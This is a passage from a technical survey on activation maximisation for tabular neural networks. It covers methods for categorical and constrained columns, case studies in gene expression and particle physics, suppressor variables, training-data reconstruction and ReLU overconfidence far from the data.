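Straight-through rounding gives the network a real category on the forward pass, then uses the derivative of the softmax on the backward pass, as if no rounding had taken place. The reported score is therefore always that of a real row, but the gradient can still favour the wrong category. In the three-category example, the gradient of 4ab + 0.5c is (0, 4, 0.5) at (1, 0, 0), which mainly favours the second category, and (4, 0, 0.5) at (0, 1, 0), which mainly favours the first. A search that starts from nearly equal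 weights alternates between these two categories, which both score 0, and lowers the weight of the third at every step, even though the third scores 0.5.

Some recent methods use several of these techniques in turn. *TorchCraft* (2026), which designs proteins, can begin with soft weights, lower the temperature, switch to straight-through rounding and finally choose the highest-scoring amino acid at each position.

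An embedding represents each category as a point in a continuous space. The search moves through this space, and its result must then be converted to a real category. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) optimised inputs to the language model BERT in this way and compared them with the 768-dimensional embeddings of real words. The best point may lie far from any real category. Zhang, John and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bayesian Optimization for Mixed-Variable Problems in the Natural Sciences* that the score at this point may overestimate the score after conversion. In their example, lubricants are represented by viscosity and boiling temperature, and the optimum could be a combination that no available lubricant has.

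A generative model can provide a similar space for whole rows. According to *FlowCF* (2026), gradient methods for finding counterfactuals for tabular data work either in the input columns or in such a latent space, and both approaches need a separate optimisation for each row.

### Fast SeqProp

*Fast activation maximization for molecular sequence design* (Linder and Seelig, 2021) presents Fast SeqProp, a well-tested method for discrete inputs that designs DNA and protein sequences. A DNA sequence of 1,000 letters resembles a row with 1,000 categorical columns.

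Linder and Seelig identify two problems with the plain softmax relaxation. The gradient almost vanishes once a weight is close to 0 or 1, and some networks predict poorly on mixtures of letters. To avoid mixtures, their method draws a single letter at each position, runs the sequence through the frozen network, and uses the straight-through gradient to update the logits that produce the weights.

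Even when the search draws real letters, these numbers can still grow large and make a letter hard to change, which slows the search. Fast SeqProp therefore normalises them at every step, then multiplies them by a scale that it also adjusts by gradient ascent. When the likely letters also raise the score, the scale grows and the draws become less random. Otherwise it shrinks, and the search explores more.

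Linder and Seelig tested the method on five networks that predict properties of DNA or RNA. It came within 1–5% of its own best result in 2,000 updates, while the plain relaxation and the earlier sampling method had not converged after 20,000. For three of the networks, its results after 200 updates were at least as good as those of the other methods after 20,000. The plain relaxation still did worse when a penalty on mixtures was added. Straight-through gradients also did better than Gumbel-softmax on several tasks.

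The method also did better in laboratory tests, by a smaller margin. Gosai, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements*, designed 200-letter DNA sequences to switch on a gene in one type of cell but not in two others. They made 12,000 sequences with each of three search methods and measured their activity in cells. The ratio of activity in the target cells to activity in the more active of the other two types was on average about 1.3 times as high for Fast SeqProp as for simulated annealing, a gradient-free search (a difference of 0.41 on a base-2 logarithmic scale).

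The normalisation does not apply directly to an ordinary table. For DNA, it averages the numbers for each letter across all positions, but columns such as housing and occupation have no categories in common. The protein version, which pools all the numbers, would be easier to adapt.

Rounding after every gradient step can stop a category from changing. Suppose a step moves housing from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0). Rounding restores (1, 0, 0), so the small change is lost before the next step, while a numeric column keeps its small changes.

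In *TABCF*, Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues (2024) suspect that this explains why several methods for counterfactual explanations favoured numeric columns in their tests. On the Adult income data, the version of DiCE (Mothilal and colleagues) they tested used numeric columns 94% of the time, although education and occupation also affected the model's output. That version rounded after every step, whereas Mothilal and colleagues describe rounding only at the end.

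TABCF passes one-hot categories to the classifier and uses Gumbel-softmax gradients. On Adult it changed 33% of the categorical columns, compared with 2% for DiCE. The difference was smaller across all five data sets, at 27% for TABCF and 18% for DiCE. TABCF also searches the latent space of a generative model, so the way it handles categories may not account for the whole difference.

### Integers, limits and fixed columns

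The simplest way to handle a count, such as missed payments, is to allow fractions during the search and round at the end. Rounding before every evaluation gives the correct score, but the score is then flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Daulton and colleagues instead treat 2.3 missed payments as a random choice, with a 70% chance of 2 and a 30% chance of 3. The average score then changes smoothly with the fraction. Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to unevenly spaced values, which could include loan terms of 12, 24 and 60 months.

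Masking holds a column at its starting value by setting its gradient entry to zero. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* notes that this makes unchangeable columns easy to handle in a direct gradient search. The mask must also cover any penalty's gradient, or the penalty will move the column towards the average. The analyst also has to choose the fixed value. If age is fixed at 30, for example, the result is a canonical input for 30-year-olds.

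Clipping can enforce a direction as well as a range. For example, setting the lower limit for education at its current level prevents the search from reducing it. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for counterfactual explanations, lets users set range and direction constraints and mark columns as unchangeable.

Re-parameterisation replaces a column with a formula that always gives a permitted value. For a column between l and u, the search can adjust a free number v and set the column to l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−v)). This keeps the column within its range. Unlike clipping, however, it never lets the column quite reach a limit, and it shrinks the gradient with respect to v towards zero near the limits.

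### Columns tied by a formula

Limits on single columns cannot keep a total equal to the sum of its parts. Suppose the bank records card debt, loan debt and total debt in thousands, and the model's score is card debt minus twice total debt. In any possible row, an extra thousand of card debt also adds a thousand to the total if loan debt stays the same, so the score falls by 1. But the gradient for (card, loans, total) is (1, 0, −2), so an unconstrained search raises card debt while lowering the total, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that more card debt raises a customer's score.

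From the row (4, 6, 10), which lists card debt, loans and total debt, a step of size 1 along the gradient leads to (5, 6, 8), where the parts add up to 11 but the total is 8. Projection replaces this with the nearest row that satisfies the formula, (4, 5, 9). Re-parameterisation removes total debt from the search and computes it from the other two columns. The gradient for card debt and loans is then (−1, −2), and a step of the same size leads to (3, 4, 7). The score rises from −16 to −14 with projection and to −11 with re-parameterisation. If the columns are standardised, the analyst must apply the formula in the original units, because standardised parts do not generally add up to a standardised total.

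A penalty on the squared mismatch is easier to add but usually leaves some mismatch. Increasing the multiplier reduces it but requires smaller search steps.

| Method | Guarantee | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | The column keeps its starting value | Linked columns may no longer fit it |
| Clipping | Each column stays within its limits | Does not enforce relations between columns |
| Projection | The row satisfies all the constraints in the projection | May be hard to compute for complicated constraints |
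| Penalty | None at a finite multiplier | The final row may still break the rule |
| Re-parameterisation | Every row satisfies the formula | Requires a suitable formula, and gradients may vanish near limits |

When these methods are combined, one can undo what another guarantees. Clipping card debt after computing the total makes the total wrong, and rounding the parts can do the same. The analyst should therefore clip and round first, recompute the total, and then check the constraints and the score on the finished row. The analyst can also filter finished rows, as Mothilal and colleagues do to remove changes that contradict known causal relations, such as gaining a higher degree while becoming younger. However, filtering may leave few rows or none.

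### Changeable columns and a budget

Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers*, combine several of these constraints in one problem. They start from a real person's row x and look for changes that make an unwanted outcome less likely, so the result is close to a counterfactual explanation. The same constraints would work for a canonical input if x were the average row.

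They divide the columns into three groups. Unchangeable columns, U, include age. Directly changeable columns, D, include diet. Indirectly changeable columns, I, include blood glucose, which responds to diet but which nobody can set directly. A second model, H, predicts the columns in I from those in D and U. If f is the predicted probability of the unwanted outcome, the problem is to choose new values x′ for the columns in D that minimise

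f(x_U, H(x′_D, x_U), x′_D)

subject to

Σᵢ [cᵢ⁺ max(0, x′ᵢ − xᵢ) + cᵢ⁻ max(0, xᵢ − x′ᵢ)] ≤ B and lᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ uᵢ.

Here cᵢ⁺ and cᵢ⁻ are the costs of raising and lowering column i by one unit, B is the total budget, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the column's limits. Because H is differentiable, the gradient for diet includes diet's direct effect and its effect through glucose. H is a form of re-parameterisation, but it is a statistical estimate and may be wrong. For total debt, the exact sum could replace H.

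Lash and colleagues solve the problem with projected gradient descent. After each step, they replace the proposed changes with the nearest set that satisfies the limits and the budget. Suppose a step proposes changes of 3 and 1 in two columns that count equally towards a budget of 2. The nearest permitted pair is (2, 0), so the projection removes the smaller change entirely. With a small enough step size, the method converges to a stationary point, where no small permitted change gives a first-order improvement. For a nonlinear model, this point is not guaranteed to be the best solution. The method also handles only continuous columns, so categories would still need one of the relaxations above.

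Lash and colleagues tested the method on records of 12,907 patients. A heart specialist helped set the costs and choose which columns could change. For one randomly selected patient, the predicted risk of cardiovascular disease fell from 32% to 3%, mostly through changes in diet and smoking. A separate model, trained on other patients, estimated the new risks as a check against overfitting. The records were historical, so nobody could test whether the changes would have prevented disease.

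In the experiments, a cost of zero could mean either that a change was free or that no one should recommend it. Lash and colleagues tested both readings, letting the column move freely to the end of its range under the first and blocking the change under the second. On the heart data, free movement gave the logistic classifier a clearly larger average reduction in risk, but they warn that some of the resulting recommendations might contradict what the specialist considered beneficial.

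## What canonical inputs have shown about trained networks

Activation maximisation has been used on tabular networks mainly to find out which columns a network relies on. The most detailed cases come from biology and particle physics, where researchers could check the results against what specialists already knew.

### Three traits from 414 genes

Wilentzik Müller and Gat-Viks studied immune cells from healthy donors, using 2,441 samples with expression levels for 414 immune-related genes. They trained separate classifiers for three traits: the stimulant the cells had received (one of three, or none), the donor's gender, and the donor's ethnicity (one of four groups).

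On raw expression levels, the best networks with one hidden layer correctly classified 98.7% of held-out samples by stimulation, 95.9% by gender and 76.2% by ethnicity. Standardising each gene raised accuracy on ethnicity to 90.75%. It also allowed smaller networks for the other traits, with 8 hidden units instead of 64 for stimulation and 2 instead of 32 for gender. A second hidden layer made no clear difference.

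The classifiers were interpreted by scoring every gene for every class in two ways, using networks with 8 hidden units trained on the standardised data. The first score was the gene's level in a canonical input for the class. The second came from saliency maps, which measure how much a small change in each gene would alter the output for one sample, averaged over all the samples in the class. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98 for each class.

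They then ranked the genes for each trait by their average absolute score across the classes and trained new networks on the top-ranked genes alone. The last column of this table compares this ranking with one from logistic regression.

| Trait | Top genes needed to nearly match all 414 | Accuracy with those genes | Genes shared with regression's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 10 | Over 98% | 6 |
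| Gender | 1 | Over 96% | 4 |
| Ethnicity | About 100 | About 90% | 4 |

The top genes make biological sense. For stimulation, the two highest-ranked genes, IL6 and IFIT2, have known roles in the immune response and gave over 96% accuracy by themselves. For gender, the top three genes all lie on the Y chromosome, and any one of them gave over 96% accuracy.

### The comparison with logistic regression

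On the standardised data, logistic regression was as accurate as the networks or slightly better. This suggests that the networks had learned something close to a linear model, which would explain the correlation of 0.98. A linear model has the same gradient at every row, so averaging the gradient over samples doesn't change it, and both methods recover the model's weights up to a scale factor. Both methods also use the gradients of the same network, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

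Averaged saliency maps and canonical inputs can disagree completely when columns interact. In the earlier loan model z = x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁). If half the approved applicants have high values in both columns and half have low values, the positive and negative gradients cancel, and the averaged saliency map scores both columns zero. The canonical inputs, (2, 2) and (−2, −2), show that both columns matter.

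Wilentzik Müller and Gat-Viks chose a data set on which conventional methods perform well, so that they could compare the rankings. They expect the techniques to extend to deep networks, but agreement on a nearly linear problem is weak evidence for that.

The two methods' top-ten lists share far more genes than the average of 0.24 expected for two random lists of ten from 414 genes. Both lists have the same first two genes for stimulation and for ethnicity, and the same first three for gender. The lists diverge further down, but top-ranked genes from either method gave similar accuracy.

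Correlated genes could explain this. A model can put its weight on one gene or spread it over several that rise and fall together, with little effect on its accuracy. For stimulation, the network's list includes the closely related genes IL28A, IL28B and IL29, while the regression's list includes only IL28A. A gene can also rank high without differing between the classes, because a model can use it as a suppressor variable to cancel noise in another column. The lower ranks may therefore reflect the particular trained model more than biology.

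Averaging over classes also gives small classes a large influence. Only 61 of the 2,441 samples belong to the "multi-racial" group, but that group accounts for a quarter of the average behind each gene's ethnicity score.

### Turning optimised inputs into feature importance

*Unsupervised and supervised learning with neural network for human transcriptome analysis* describes a network that takes the expression levels of 978 genes, compresses them to 30 features, and classifies the sample as tumour or normal. The study used 16,532 tumour samples and 3,202 normal ones, and the network correctly classified 96% of the tumour samples and 94% of the normal ones.

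To rate the genes, they averaged the random input patterns that activated each unit most strongly, then multiplied these averages from layer to layer. If a gene averages 0.5 in the patterns that activate a hidden unit, and that unit averages 0.4 in the patterns that activate the "tumour" output, the gene contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through that unit. Its total contribution is the sum over all such paths.

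This multiplication treats the network roughly as a chain of linear steps. The result is not a canonical input for the whole network, because the best pattern for one layer may be impossible for the layers below to produce.

The gene ratings were stable across ten rounds of cross-validation. The researchers then tested 1,217 categories of gene function for links to the highly rated genes and found 165 significant at p < 0.05. Of these, 57 concerned development, 21 metabolism and 7 cell proliferation. They concluded that the network recognises patterns of tumour development, in line with earlier work connecting cancer and development. However, about 61 categories would pass that threshold by chance if there were no real links and no correction for the number of tests. The 57 development categories are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 1,217 concern development.

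Bautiste and colleagues designed the importance scores in *Explaintable* to work with any deep-learning model for tables. Their results are preliminary, and they suggest also using the method to study biases in language models. Using the scores to discard columns is less demanding than using them to explain a class, because the ranking only has to separate useful columns from useless ones. But a column whose value doesn't change in one search may still be useful. For example, in the model z = x₁x₂, where the inputs are standardised income and requested loan, income has a zero gradient whenever the loan is exactly average.

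Tabular uses of activation maximisation remain uncommon. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) applies it to image networks but uses Sobol indices for a small diabetes network with eight input columns. A first-order Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that comes from one column alone, and second-order indices measure interactions between pairs of columns. For z = x₁x₂ with independent columns centred on zero, both first-order indices are zero and the interaction accounts for all the variance.

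In the diabetes network, glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices. When Miao and Matveev retrained the network on these three and insulin, it reached about 80% accuracy, close to the original result. When it was trained on the other four columns, accuracy was about 69%. A similar baseline would help in judging the ten-gene result for stimulation. The makers of the gene panel chose its genes for their role in the cell's response, so ten lower-ranked genes might also do well.

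### Preferred rows for hidden units

Activation maximisation can also show what a hidden unit responds to. A unit in the first hidden layer applies its activation function to a weighted sum of the columns, so its weights give its preferred direction. Deeper units can respond to several patterns, in which case a single preferred row may be misleading.

Suppose a deeper unit in the bank's network computes

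h = max(0, x₁ − 1) + max(0, x₂ − 1),

where x₁ is income and x₂ is years in the current job, both standardised and limited to between −3 and 3. The highest value is 4, at (3, 3), which suggests that the unit detects applicants with a high income and a long time in the job. In fact, either is enough to activate it, since (3, 0) and (0, 3) both give 2. A unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3) has the same preferred row but gives 0 at (3, 0) and (0, 3), so it does need both.

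Running many searches that stop at a moderate activation can distinguish these units. With a threshold of 1.5, a search on the first unit starting at (2, 0) stops at (2.5, 0) without changing the time in the job, and one starting at (0, 2) stops at (0, 2.5).

Two years before the gene-expression study, Roxlo and Reece (2018) used this approach on a table with 19 columns in *Opening the black box of neural nets*. Their networks distinguished simulated particle collisions that produce stops, hypothetical partners of the top quark, from ordinary background collisions. The columns described two leptons (electrons or muons), two jets of particles, and the missing momentum carried by undetected particles.

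Roxlo and Reece started from many random rows and followed the gradient of a chosen unit until its activation passed a threshold. They plotted the final rows two or three columns at a time. In the important columns, the rows form clusters with sharp edges, but Roxlo and Reece warn that the threshold creates these edges and that the unit's response probably changes smoothly there.

They did not simply examine the highest-scoring real rows, partly because of correlated columns and partly because there may be too few such rows to reveal a pattern.

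The method was first tried on two toy problems. In a network trained to recognise whether the product of two numbers is negative, two early units had learned something like x + y and y − x, and the network had mostly solved the problem by the fifth hidden layer. Another network learned which map coordinates lie on land in Hawaii. Its units each covered a slice of the map, and later layers combined the slices into more complicated shapes. A hidden unit's preferred rows may therefore show only a fragment of a pattern that has no clear meaning on its own.

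### What the physics networks had learned

When the stops were heavy, a unit in the second hidden layer responded to large missing momentum combined with energetic leptons pointing away from it. Physicists already had a variable for such searches, but computing it requires a minimisation over every way of dividing the missing momentum between two unseen particles. The preferred rows suggested that a simpler selection would capture much of that variable's power. As a check, Roxlo and Reece built simple formulas from the clusters and compared them with the unit's output on the simulated data. Even a weighted sum of five columns described the output fairly well.

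In a harder case, the network responded to either very large missing momentum or leptons pointing away from it, two conditions that rarely occur together. Roxlo and Reece think the network was moving between two strategies, using lepton directions to reject ordinary top-quark events when missing momentum was moderate, and accepting events in which the particles were probably recoiling from an extra jet when it was very large. The events with the most signal-like scores tended to have more energetic extra jets, although the network seemed to select mainly on missing momentum. A single optimised row could easily combine both conditions and misrepresent typical events.

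Earlier work on the third case had shown that stops only slightly heavier than top quarks tend to produce leptons on opposite sides of the detector. The preferred rows also placed the two leptons at roughly equal angles from the missing momentum, which was unexpected. The simulated data confirmed that stops were relatively more common in such events. Another cluster of preferred rows, with both leptons on the same side, had no matching excess in the data, and Roxlo and Reece could not explain it.

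They note that the search can reach physically impossible rows, where a network may behave unpredictably. Checking each pattern against data helps separate useful discoveries from such behaviour. In *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025) similarly sample many inputs that a model assigns to a chosen class, look for a common feature, and test its importance separately. Their generated "goldfish" images consistently contained orange, so they tested the classifier on real goldfish photographs with altered colours. With a table, one could change the suspected column in real rows and measure the effect on the score.

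### Naming features from real rows

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) describes learned features using real training rows instead of optimised ones. It adds a sparse autoencoder to an ordinary network. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden layer's activations as a set of features, with a penalty that encourages it to use few features at once. The aim is for each feature to have a single meaning, whereas an ordinary hidden unit may respond to several unrelated patterns.

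For each feature, they collect the training rows that activate it strongly. A rule-learning program then looks for a short rule that separates these rows from the rest. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the features, so each weight shows whether a feature raises or lowers the probability of a class. On the Adult income data, the system's macro F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, was 0.795, compared with 0.796 for an ordinary network. These are three of its 64 features:

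| Rule | Rows that strongly activate the feature | Rows covered by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not married, education level below 13, capital gain at most 8,028 | 15,294 | 11,625 |
| Female, aged 18 or under, works at most 24 hours a week | 978 | 236 |
| Capital gain above 34,569 | 212 | 153 |

Elhadri and colleagues set the program to accept only rules whose matching training rows all activate the feature strongly. A rule can still miss many of the rows that activate its feature. The second rule covers only 24% of them, so "girls who work part-time" would be a poor name for that feature.

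Some features get no rule, although the model uses them. The rules also depend on the threshold for strong activation, which the researchers chose to maximise the number of features with a rule. A prediction on the Adult data involves about 29 active features on average, so explaining it fully would require a long list of rules.

Using real rows avoids impossible combinations but brings back the problem of correlated columns. A rule may include marital status because unmarried people in the data tend to be younger, even if the feature responds only to age. Activation maximisation could help check this. If searches from many starting rows consistently changed age but left marital status alone, the inclusion of marital status in the rule would be doubtful.

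### What happens between input and output

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses the neuroscience term "preferred stimuli" for the results of activation maximisation. Knowing the stimulus and the response does not reveal the circuit that connects them, in either a brain or an artificial network.

For example, one network might compute its score with a single hidden unit, max(0, 2x₁), while another sums two identical units, each computing max(0, x₁). The networks give the same score for every row, so they have the same gradients and canonical inputs. Setting one hidden unit to zero would distinguish them, because it removes the whole score in the first network and half of it in the second.

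Recording which units are active on a canonical input does not show which ones affect the class, because a unit can respond strongly and still have no effect if later layers give it no weight. Finding the units that do affect the class requires changing their values and observing the output. Roxlo and Reece do this by replacing one value with another drawn from the data and recording the average change in a later unit. They apply this measure to input columns and to units in earlier layers, but it assumes that the values vary independently.

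*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) draws random inputs, keeps those whose output vector points in nearly the same direction as a chosen target, and uses them to test which parts of the network are relevant. The resulting description of the network applies only to those inputs.

A set of canonical inputs could serve the same purpose, but the results might not apply to ordinary rows. In a ReLU network, an extreme income can activate units that are off for every applicant in the training data. The network may therefore use different units to produce the highest score than it uses for most of the bank's decisions.

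### Whether canonical inputs reproduce training rows

Privacy researchers also use activation maximisation, under the name "model inversion", to try to recover training data from a model. A canonical input can resemble the training data if a class contains only a few similar examples, but in general there is no reason for it to match any particular row.

A linear model shows why. If a straight line can separate the two classes, training drives the weights towards the direction that leaves the widest margin between them. That direction depends only on the training rows closest to the boundary. Suppose that, in the two-column bank model, these are an approved applicant at (0.6, 0.2) and a refused applicant at (−0.2, 0.6). The weights are then

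2.5 × (0.6, 0.2) − 2.5 × (−0.2, 0.6) = (2, −1).

The canonical input lies along these weights. With the earlier penalty of λ = 0.1, it is (0.92, −0.46). This represents an applicant with below-average debt, although both training applicants have above-average debt. It reflects the difference between the two training applicants and does not resemble either of them.

Dedicated reconstruction attacks use a more general form of this relationship. For certain networks trained for long enough with gradient descent, the weights θ approximately satisfy

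θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ φ(xᵢ, θ).

Here φ is the network's output, xᵢ is a training row, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), and λᵢ is a non-negative number. The gradient is with respect to the weights. The attack searches for a set of rows and λᵢ values that together reproduce the known weights. It works best for rows near the decision boundary, whereas activation maximisation moves its input away from the boundary towards extreme scores.

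In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) compared activation maximisation with a dedicated reconstruction attack, using classifiers that take 768 numbers describing an image. These inputs are much like rows of a numeric table, except that the researchers can turn them back into pictures. With 100 training images, the attack recovered many recognisable examples. Activation maximisation produced images somewhat related to the training classes, but they were clearly worse reconstructions.

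The attack recovered more examples when the network had more weights relative to the number of unknown values, and it worked poorly on linear models. Oz and colleagues count one unknown for each column in each training row, plus one more per row. Their networks had about 385,000 weights for 76,900 unknowns. By the same count, the gene-expression network for stimulation had about 3,400 weights for a million unknowns, far too few to determine its training rows.

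*On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) compared activation maximisation with a dedicated reconstruction attack on image networks whose output stays the same when an image is reflected or rotated. Activation maximisation had a higher reconstruction error, meaning its images were less similar to the training images, in all six settings. For 50 small colour photographs, its error was 0.446, against 0.346 for the attack. For 50 handwritten digits, neither method did well, with errors of 0.482 and 0.464. Making the attack generate its images through an untrained image network, which favours natural-looking pictures, reduced its error on the digits to 0.285.

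More specialised inversion methods can recover data that closely resemble the training set. *TLDR* (Suhail, Gupta and Sethi, 2026) reconstructs images from multi-class classifiers with a range of architectures, using only the trained model. The method adapts network inversion to exploit differences in how a classifier treats its training data. A bank that publishes its model therefore can't assume that its applicants' records are safe just because ordinary canonical inputs look nothing like them.

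## Why the preferred input is often an unrealistic row

An unrealistic row breaks a rule of the table, such as the requirement that a total equal the sum of its parts, or lies where real data are absent or very rare. A search can return such a row even when the classifier is accurate and the optimiser works perfectly, because training fits the classifier to separate the classes, and a row can be easy to assign to a class without resembling the class's members.

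### The missing term in Bayes' rule

For a row x and a class y, Bayes' rule gives

log p(x | y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(y).

The left side measures how common rows like x are among members of the class. On the right, the classifier estimates log p(y | x), the log probability of the class given the row. log p(x) measures how common such rows are in the whole table, and log p(y) measures how common the class is. For a chosen class, log p(y) is the same for every row. A typical member of the class therefore has a high sum of log p(y | x) and log p(x), but activation maximisation raises only log p(y | x).

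Suppose repayment depends on income and debt in the same way at two banks, but one lends to students and the other to retired people. A perfect classifier would be the same function at both banks, so the same search would produce the same preferred input, which can't describe a typical repaying customer at both.

Montavon and colleagues point out that adding log p(x) to the objective makes its maximum the most likely member of the class, up to errors in the classifier and the density model. The squared penalty −λ‖x‖² is already a crude version of log p(x). Up to a constant, it is the log density of a normal distribution in which all columns are independent and have variance 1/(2λ), so it ignores correlations between columns.

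If Srinivas and Fleuret are right that a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of the data, maximising a logit may include some of the missing term. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not require the logits to contain this information.

### A useful column that says nothing about the class

Suppose a bank uses applicants' income, x₁, and the price level in their town, x₂, to predict whether they will repay a loan. Half of all applicants repay. Within each class, income and price level follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so incomes tend to be higher where prices are higher. The average row is (1, 0) for people who repay and (−1, 0) for people who default. The price level has the same distribution in both classes, so it doesn't help predict repayment by itself.

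The best possible classifier for these data is linear, with weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. Here Σ has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, which gives w ≈ (5.6, −4.4). The logit gap is therefore z = 5.6x₁ − 4.4x₂, and the model subtracts local prices from income.

Subtracting the price level makes sense because a high income is better evidence that a person can repay if they live in a cheap town. In an expensive town, it may only reflect local prices. The price level is a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to cancel noise in the income column. Income alone is enough to classify 84% of applicants correctly, and adding the price level raises this to 95%.

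The canonical input lies along w, so it combines a high income with a low price level. Measuring how unusual this is requires a distance that allows for the correlation. The Mahalanobis distance of a row x from a class mean μ is

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

With uncorrelated columns, Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary distance after dividing each column by its standard deviation. If the columns are correlated, it is also large for rows that depart from the usual relationship between them. For example, the rows (2.3, 1.9) and (2.3, −1.9) are both 2.3 units from the mean of the repaying class by ordinary distance. The first has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.9 and the second 5.1, because a high income is normal in an expensive town and rare in a very cheap one.

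The next table compares the class mean with canonical inputs of different lengths. For two normally distributed columns, the fraction of the class farther than d from its mean is exp(−d²/2).

| Row (income, prices) | Length | Probability of repayment | Mahalanobis distance from class mean | Share of class farther out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the class mean | 1 | 0.996 | 0 | 100% |
| (0.78, −0.62) | 1 | 0.9992 | 0.78 | 74% |
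| (1.56, −1.25) | 2 | 0.9999993 | 2.9 | 1.6% |
| (2.34, −1.87) | 3 | above 0.999999999 | 5.1 | 1 in 430,000 |

Bayes' rule shows what the search gains and loses by moving from the class mean to the row of length 3.

| Row | log p(y \| x) | log p(x) | −log p(y) | log p(x \| y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.004 | −2.02 | 0.69 | −1.33 |
| (2.34, −1.87) | −0.000 | −14.99 | 0.69 | −14.30 |

The move raises the classifier's term by 0.004 and lowers log p(x) by about 13. A plain search registers only the gain.

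The extreme score and the low price level are separate problems. The row (3.84, 0) has the same logit gap as the row of length 3 but an average price level, and it is still 4.7 units from the class mean. Most of the distance therefore comes from requiring such a high score. The canonical input of length 1 is plausible, since 74% of people who repay are farther from their class mean. An analyst could confirm that it is realistic and still wrongly conclude that people who repay tend to live in cheap towns.

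A Mahalanobis distance of 5.1 is extreme only because this table has two columns. For normally distributed data, the average squared distance equals the number of columns, so a distance of about 20 would be ordinary in a table of 414 genes.

### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same difficulty when they used linear classifiers to locate brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a model's weights, which they call an extraction filter, from an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each column. The filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, so we can't tell from a single weight which of the two it is for. They warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights could cut the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

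In one of their examples, the class means are 1.5 and −1.5 in one measurement channel and zero in the other. The informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, the uninformative one 0.04, and the best combination of the two 0.92. That combination gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The uninformative channel's weight is positive here but negative in the bank example, so neither the size nor the sign of a weight shows how a column relates to the class.

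For linear models, Haufe and colleagues prove that weights can be converted into a pattern. Suppose each row is a sum of two parts, a pattern multiplied by the model's output and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output. Exactly one pattern satisfies this condition. With a single output z it is

a = Cov(x, z) / Var(z).

Across all the bank's applicants, the covariance with z is 7.56 for income and zero for the price level, and the variance of z is 42.0. Dividing the covariances by the variance gives the pattern (0.18, 0). In a linear fit to the data, each extra unit of z is associated with 0.18 more income and no change in the price level.

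A canonical input for a linear model follows the model's weights, not the pattern, which is how the columns vary with the model's output. The weights and the pattern point in the same direction if the columns are uncorrelated and have equal variances, but few real tables meet those conditions. Haufe and colleagues say that nonlinear models have the same problem, but their method for converting weights into patterns applies only to linear models.

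*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses the case with the bank example's class means and any correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best weights satisfy w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂, so the suppressor has zero weight only when the correlation is zero. When the correlation is not zero and s₂ is small enough, the suppressor's weight is larger in magnitude than the informative column's.

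Other explanation methods also assign importance to suppressors. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error rises when the analyst shuffles one column. In the bank example, Wilming and colleagues' formula, which rescales the weights to length 1, gives a permutation importance of 2.34 for income and 0.78 for prices. In simulations, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same weakness in SHAP and several other methods. It also cautions that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between applications.

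Whether this counts as an error depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the class, so by that definition the price level should score zero. But the bank's accuracy would fall from 95% to 84% without it, so someone who wants to know what the model relies on has good reason to call it important. A canonical input is evidence that the model relies on a column, but not that the column is associated with the class.

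### Confidence far from the data in ReLU networks

In the linear model, moving the input far enough along the weight vector brings the probability as close to 1 as the analyst likes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks behave similarly in almost every direction.

1. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the columns plus a constant.
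2. Take a row x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one of them for good.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ contains the class's weights there and aₖ is a constant. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls ahead of the others by an amount that grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

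The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, and Hein and colleagues expect practically every normally trained network to meet this condition. The phrase "almost every direction" excludes directions in which classes tie exactly.

A network with one column shows the effect. Let x be standardised income and

z = 3 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 2) − 3.

The slope is 3 for incomes between 0 and 2, and 1 for incomes above 2. Suppose the highest income in the training data is 3, where z is 4 and the probability is 0.98. At an income of 10, z is 11 and the probability is 0.99998. No applicant in the data justifies this increase, which occurs because the last straight piece of the function continues forever.

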